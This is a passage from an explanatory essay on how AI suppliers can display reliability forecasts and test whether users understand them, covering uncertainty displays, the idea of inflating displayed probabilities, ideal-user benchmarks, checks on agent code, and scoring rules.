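Participants did worst on the questions about uncertainty. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading a note that explained it. The band also lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7, although they did about as well on the other questions. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad when a forecast is uncertain, but several participants didn't know what to do with the information. One suggested planning extra staff for days when the absence forecast was uncertain. Participants always saw the version with past results last, so practice may explain why they scored higher with it on the final question.

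A range can work better than a single figure when people can use it to plan. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Some drivers saw only average earnings, and others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. The ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it. Daily estimates and more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they trusted it little, but relying on it helps them only if the estimates are good.

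A driver probably understands a dollar range more easily than a ward manager understands a shaded band. If the supplier's 95% success rate is based on 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. "Expect 17 to 20 successes out of 20 on average, most likely 19" would express that uncertainty in a way users can plan around, and they would have no band to misread.

Showing more probabilities doesn't reliably improve decisions either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's answers to puzzles, six out of ten of which were correct. On visual puzzles, people who also saw the AI's probability for every possible answer got 60.5% right, but the advantage over other kinds of AI help was too small to rule out chance. On verbal logic questions, people who saw the probabilities got 47% right,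 about the same as those who saw only the AI's answer, while those who read the AI's explanation got 72.5% right. Explanations may help most when readers can check the reasoning.

Displays can also become crowded. Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2010), in *A Demonstration of "Less Can Be More" in Risk Graphics*, describe online tools for breast cancer patients that typically show four outcomes at once, including survival and deaths from other causes. A supplier who put all four descriptions of the 20-case forecast on one screen might crowd it in the same way. A better display would first show the description that suits the task and let users open the others.

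### Altering the displayed probability

Some researchers propose changing the number that people see. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) try to cancel out the decision weights of prospect theory by displaying a more extreme number. In a shorter version, Nizri and colleagues (2026) give the example that if people perceive 90% as 80%, the system should show an 80% chance as 90%.

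The method has two steps. The software first calibrates its probabilities against past outcomes. It then looks for the number whose decision weight equals the calibrated probability p, and displays that number. Nizri and colleagues set γ in the weighting formula at 0.71, based on a survey of Americans. The formula has no simple inverse, so they approximate the displayed number as:

p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

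The approximation is close for most probabilities, but it fails for very reliable systems. If the calibrated probability is 95%, solving the original formula numerically gives a displayed forecast of 99%, while the approximation gives 100.7%. The approximation exceeds 100% for any calibrated probability between about 91% and 100%.

Nizri and colleagues tested the method in two experiments. In one, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the system's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay. Different groups saw raw, calibrated or altered probabilities, and everyone learned the outcome each time.

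People's decisions followed the altered, calibrated forecasts most closely in both experiments, although in the loan study the difference from altered, uncalibrated forecasts could have been due to chance. Calibration alone made almost no difference. Altering the forecasts did not change how much people said they trusted the system.

These results don't show that people made better decisions. The researchers measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions, and altered forecasts are more spread out, which tends to raise a correlation even if people respond to the numbers in the same way. Another group saw equally spread-out forecasts followed by random outcomes, and its correlation was lower. But those participants could learn that the forecasts were useless, so the comparison doesn't rule out the wider spread as the cause of the higher correlation.

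The main objection to altering the displayed number is that it makes the number false. Someone who reads 99% instead of 95% would expect 19.8 successes in 20 cases instead of 19, and an 82% chance of no failures instead of 36%. A user who should step in once the risk of failure reaches 3% would see a risk of 1% and not step in, although the true risk is 5%. Users who see results may also learn to correct the number, as people did with shifted confidence scores in Li and Steyvers's experiment. The alteration would then lose its effect on experienced users but still mislead new ones.

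Defenders of exaggerated displays can reply that people act on the probability they perceive, so an honest number can mislead them too. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. But an exaggerated display may be a poor way to teach people to make their own judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged images of blood cells before and after practising with an AI. Their own judgments became better calibrated if the AI had displayed overly cautious probabilities, but not if it had displayed its well-calibrated and more extreme ones.

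That experiment supports altering probabilities for teaching, but in the opposite direction from what Nizri and colleagues propose. The paper reporting it also rejects secret changes, and says that the calibrated probability should remain available and that any altered version should state its purpose. An AI supplier could meet that condition by showing the calibrated "95%" beside the adjusted "99%", but users who saw both would have little reason to act on the adjusted figure.

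## Testing whether people understand the forecast

Some users will misread a forecast however the supplier displays it. To find out how they misread it, the supplier can give people forecasts with known answers and ask them for a count, a probability, a rating and a decision. Each needs its own question, because a person can get one right and another badly wrong.

### Setting up the test

Suppose participants are responsible for batches of invoices, and the client rejects any batch that contains a mistake. Participants lose 400 points for each rejected batch. They can let the AI aid process the batch, or give up 200 points to do it by hand without any mistakes. Doing it by hand is therefore better when the chance that the AI fails at least once is above 50%.

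The supplier chooses forecasts that vary in both success rate and batch size, and works out the correct answers beforehand.

| Success rate per case | Cases | Average successes | Chance of no failures | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 59% | Let it run |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 12% | Take over |
| 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 60% | Let it run |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 36% | Take over |
| 99% | 20 | 19.8 | 82% | Let it run |
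| 99% | 100 | 99 | 37% | Take over |

A participant will get half of these decisions right by looking only at the success rate or by always making the same choice.

Participants need to know that the success rate applies to each case, that failures are independent, and how their answers earn or lose points. Otherwise a wrong answer may only mean that they made different assumptions about the task. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of people making decisions with an AI's help. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best choice.

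The count question should be how many cases the aid would get right on average over many batches of the same kind. The words "on average" matter because, for 10 cases at 95%, the most likely result is 10 successes but the average is 9.5. For the probability, the supplier can ask how many of 100 such batches would have no failures. Participants then rate the aid's reliability from 1 to 7 and choose whether to take over. Half of them should make that choice first, since a question about perfect batches may alert people to a risk they would otherwise overlook.

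The supplier scores the count and the probability by how far they are from the correct answers, and the decision by the average number of points it loses. For 20 cases at 95%, letting the aid run loses 57 more points on average than doing the batch by hand, as in the earlier example of linked steps.

### One participant's answers

Suppose a participant gives these answers for the batch of 20 cases at 95%, and never takes over any of the six batches.

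| Question | Participant's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average successes | 19 | 19 |
| Chance of no failures | 95% | 36% |
| Reliability, from 1 to 7 | 6 | None |
| Decision | Let it run | Take over |

The count suggests that the participant knows the 95% applies to each case. Someone who thought it was the chance that every case in the batch would succeed should expect nearly 20 successes.

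In the second answer, the participant mistakenly applies the 95% to the whole batch and so puts the risk of rejection at 5% instead of 64%.

The decision is also wrong, but it is reasonable given that estimate. A 5% risk of losing 400 points means an average loss of only 20 points, far less than the 200 lost by doing the work by hand. Explaining the scoring again would not help this participant, but displaying the 64% risk probably would. If the participant had answered 36% and still let the aid run, the supplier would have to look for another cause, such as confusion about the scoring or a taste for gambling.

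A satisfaction survey would probably have missed all of this, because the participant has no reason to suspect a misreading and might well call the forecast clear and helpful. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* that most studies of how to display uncertainty rely on people's reports of satisfaction or confidence, or on how accurately they read the graph. This participant would have got full marks on a test with only the count question.

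### What a rating can show

The participant's rating of 6 can't be right or wrong because nothing defines what a 6 means. The supplier could define it as between 1 and 10 failures per 100 cases. A 6 would then be right for this aid, but the rating would be another estimate of the failure rate.

The supplier can also score people's choices in a bet, like the one in the earlier robot experiment. Participants could choose between a bet that pays $10 if the aid gets all 20 cases right and a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning $10. Someone who believes the aid has a 95% chance of getting all 20 right will choose the bet over a ticket with a 90% chance, although any ticket with a chance above 36% is better than the bet.

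An ordinary rating is still useful for comparing forecasts. A batch of 20 cases, each with a 95% chance of success, is almost as likely to be perfect as a batch of 100 cases at 99% each. A participant who rates the two about the same is probably thinking about whole batches, while one who rates the second much higher is probably thinking about single cases. Neither interpretation is wrong, but the supplier learns which one the participant is using.

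### Comparing people with an ideal user

A raw score doesn't show how well someone used the forecast, because a person can earn a good score without reading it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always makes the choice with the best average result. It also calculates how well this decision-maker would do by following one fixed policy, regardless of the details of each case.

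In the invoice test, someone who ignores the forecasts does best by taking over every batch and doing it by hand, which loses 200 points per batch. An ideal user who reads the forecasts loses 166 on average, so reading them saves 34 points per batch. The participant who never takes over loses 210, more than if they had taken over every batch.

The supplier can then work out how much of the 44-point gap between 210 and 166 comes from misjudged probabilities and how much from poor choices. Wu and colleagues make a similar split when they reanalyse experiments on graphs. The supplier calculates how many points each participant would have lost by acting on their own stated probabilities. Suppose this participant always gives the success rate as the chance of a perfect batch. Acting on those answers would mean always letting the aid run, which again loses 210 points, so the whole gap comes from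 misjudged probabilities. If another participant stated every probability correctly and still never took over, the same 44-point gap would come entirely from poor choices.

People can also take over the right number of batches but pick the wrong ones. An ideal user takes over three of the six. Someone who takes over the other three loses 244 points per batch, more than the participant who never takes over. Guo and colleagues found this kind of error in an earlier experiment, where people answered law school admission questions with an AI's advice. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused only a small loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

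*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* by Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warns that a change can improve people's accuracy merely by making them accept more of an AI's recommendations. In the invoice test, a display could improve results merely by making people rely on the AI less. A display that frightened the participant into taking over every batch would cut the average cost from 210 to 200, even if the participant still couldn't tell a risky batch from a safe one.

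### Estimates and decisions from the same display

In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) showed 622 people graphs of how many points a fantasy sports team might score with and without a new player. For each graph, participants estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to spend $1 million of game money on the player for a better chance at a $3.17 million award. The player was worth buying in half of the graphs.

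The displays that gave the most accurate estimates did not always lead to the best decisions. Among graphs without a marked average, dot displays gave the most accurate estimates (an average error of about 9 percentage points) and plain intervals the least accurate (about 15). But when the possible scores were widely spread, intervals were among the displays that biased decisions least. Many people who estimated poorly still made good decisions. Kale and colleagues suggest that people may use different mental shortcuts for estimating and for deciding.

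Wu and colleagues calculated that participants' decisions earned nearly as much as an ideal user's would have, but decisions based on their stated estimates would have earned noticeably less. The estimate question may explain part of this difference, because the award depended on the team scoring at least 100 points, while participants estimated the chance that it would score more with the player than without. Participants also earned money only for their decisions. A supplier should therefore ask for the probability that the decision depends on, which in the invoice test is the chance of a perfect batch, and reward both the estimate and the decision.

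Guo and colleagues report the opposite pattern in a study where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants did better when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no. A good score on one kind of answer is therefore weak evidence of how well people do on the other.

### Confidence and finding failures

In the invoice test, taking over always prevents the failure. In practice, users often check the AI's work instead, and they may not know whether their check was good enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the final code met all the requirements.

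Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. The share they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but their confidence hardly varied. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had missed it. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed.

Participants saw their results before the second round. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly because of practice, but their confidence predicted their success no better than before.

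These ratings have the same weakness as reliability ratings. A 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right, so the study can't show exactly how overconfident people were. Participants also saw no forecast of the agent's failures. But the results show that asking people how confident they feel is a poor way to find out whether they are catching mistakes. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed.

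In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required automatic check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

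A supplier whose users check the aid's work should therefore plant known failures and count how many of them the users find. The result also helps show whether checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, checks had to reveal about 44% of failures to be worthwhile. Participants in this study fixed only 39%, though the researchers had designed the defects to be hard to spot.

### Paying for honest probabilities

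Participants may give careless or exaggerated probabilities if their answers have no consequences for them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes a payment rule that rewards honest answers. In the final phase of the paper's blood-cell experiment, participants could win a $4 bonus. Their chance of winning was 1 minus their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities.

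To see why honesty pays, suppose someone believes that an event has probability q but reports r. The average squared error they expect is:

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the error is smallest when r equals q. For a batch with a 36% chance of being perfect, reporting 36% gives a 77% chance of the bonus, while reporting 95% gives a 42% chance. Because there is a single prize, people should want the highest chance of winning it whether they dislike risk or enjoy it.

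Other rules that sound fair can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. If the bonus fell in proportion to the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, someone who believed 36% would do best by reporting 0%.

Participants didn't need to follow the algebra, because the researchers told them that greater certainty would improve their chance of the bonus if they were right but sharply reduce it if they were wrong. During the first two phases, participants also learned after every 50 judgments what their chance would have been.

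The payment rule rewards people for reporting what they believe but doesn't make their beliefs accurate. The paper cites earlier research in which neither such rules nor feedback on outcomes improved calibration. Its results fit this. All three groups could win the bonus, but only the group that saw the overly cautious AI became better calibrated. The paper doesn't compare people with and without the bonus, so it can't show how much the payment mattered.

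Payments for decisions must also make the forecast worth reading. If participants in the invoice test start each batch with 400 points and keep what is left, those who ignore the forecast and always take over keep 200, while ideal users keep 234 on average, or 17% more. Wu and colleagues found that the reward for reading the display was less than 10% in the bus-arrival experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. About 80% of decisions with one dot display earned at least 90% of the best possible amount, but someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96%.

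### Common flaws

Some tests use only one forecast, as the loan study did with its 75% accurate AI. If every participant in the invoice test saw only 20 cases at 99%, someone who always lets the aid run would seem to understand the forecast perfectly. Even an ideal user would gain nothing from reading the forecast, because the same choice would be best every time.

Other tests, such as the flight-route experiment, leave out the costs. Two people who make different choices in such a test may have understood the risk equally well but imagined different costs.

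A test without feedback measures only first impressions, while real users see results and may correct their mistakes. But feedback from the start would make it hard to tell whether people understood the display or learned from the results. The supplier can avoid this by running a first round without feedback and a second with it. Hullman and colleagues point out that people can learn little from any single result, so the feedback should cover many. For example, the supplier could show 20 simulated batches of 20 cases, where each case has a 95% chance of success. About seven batches would have no failures, whereas a participant who answered that a batch had a 95% chance of no failures would expect 19.

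The last common flaw is judging a probability or a decision by a single outcome. Hullman and colleagues describe someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. The decision may still have been the best one given the forecast. In the invoice test, a participant who wrongly lets the aid run will get a perfect batch 36% of the time. On those batches, the incorrect answer of 95% has a squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.41 for the correct answer of 36%. Over many batches, the average squared error is 0.58 for the incorrect answer and 0.23 for the correct one.
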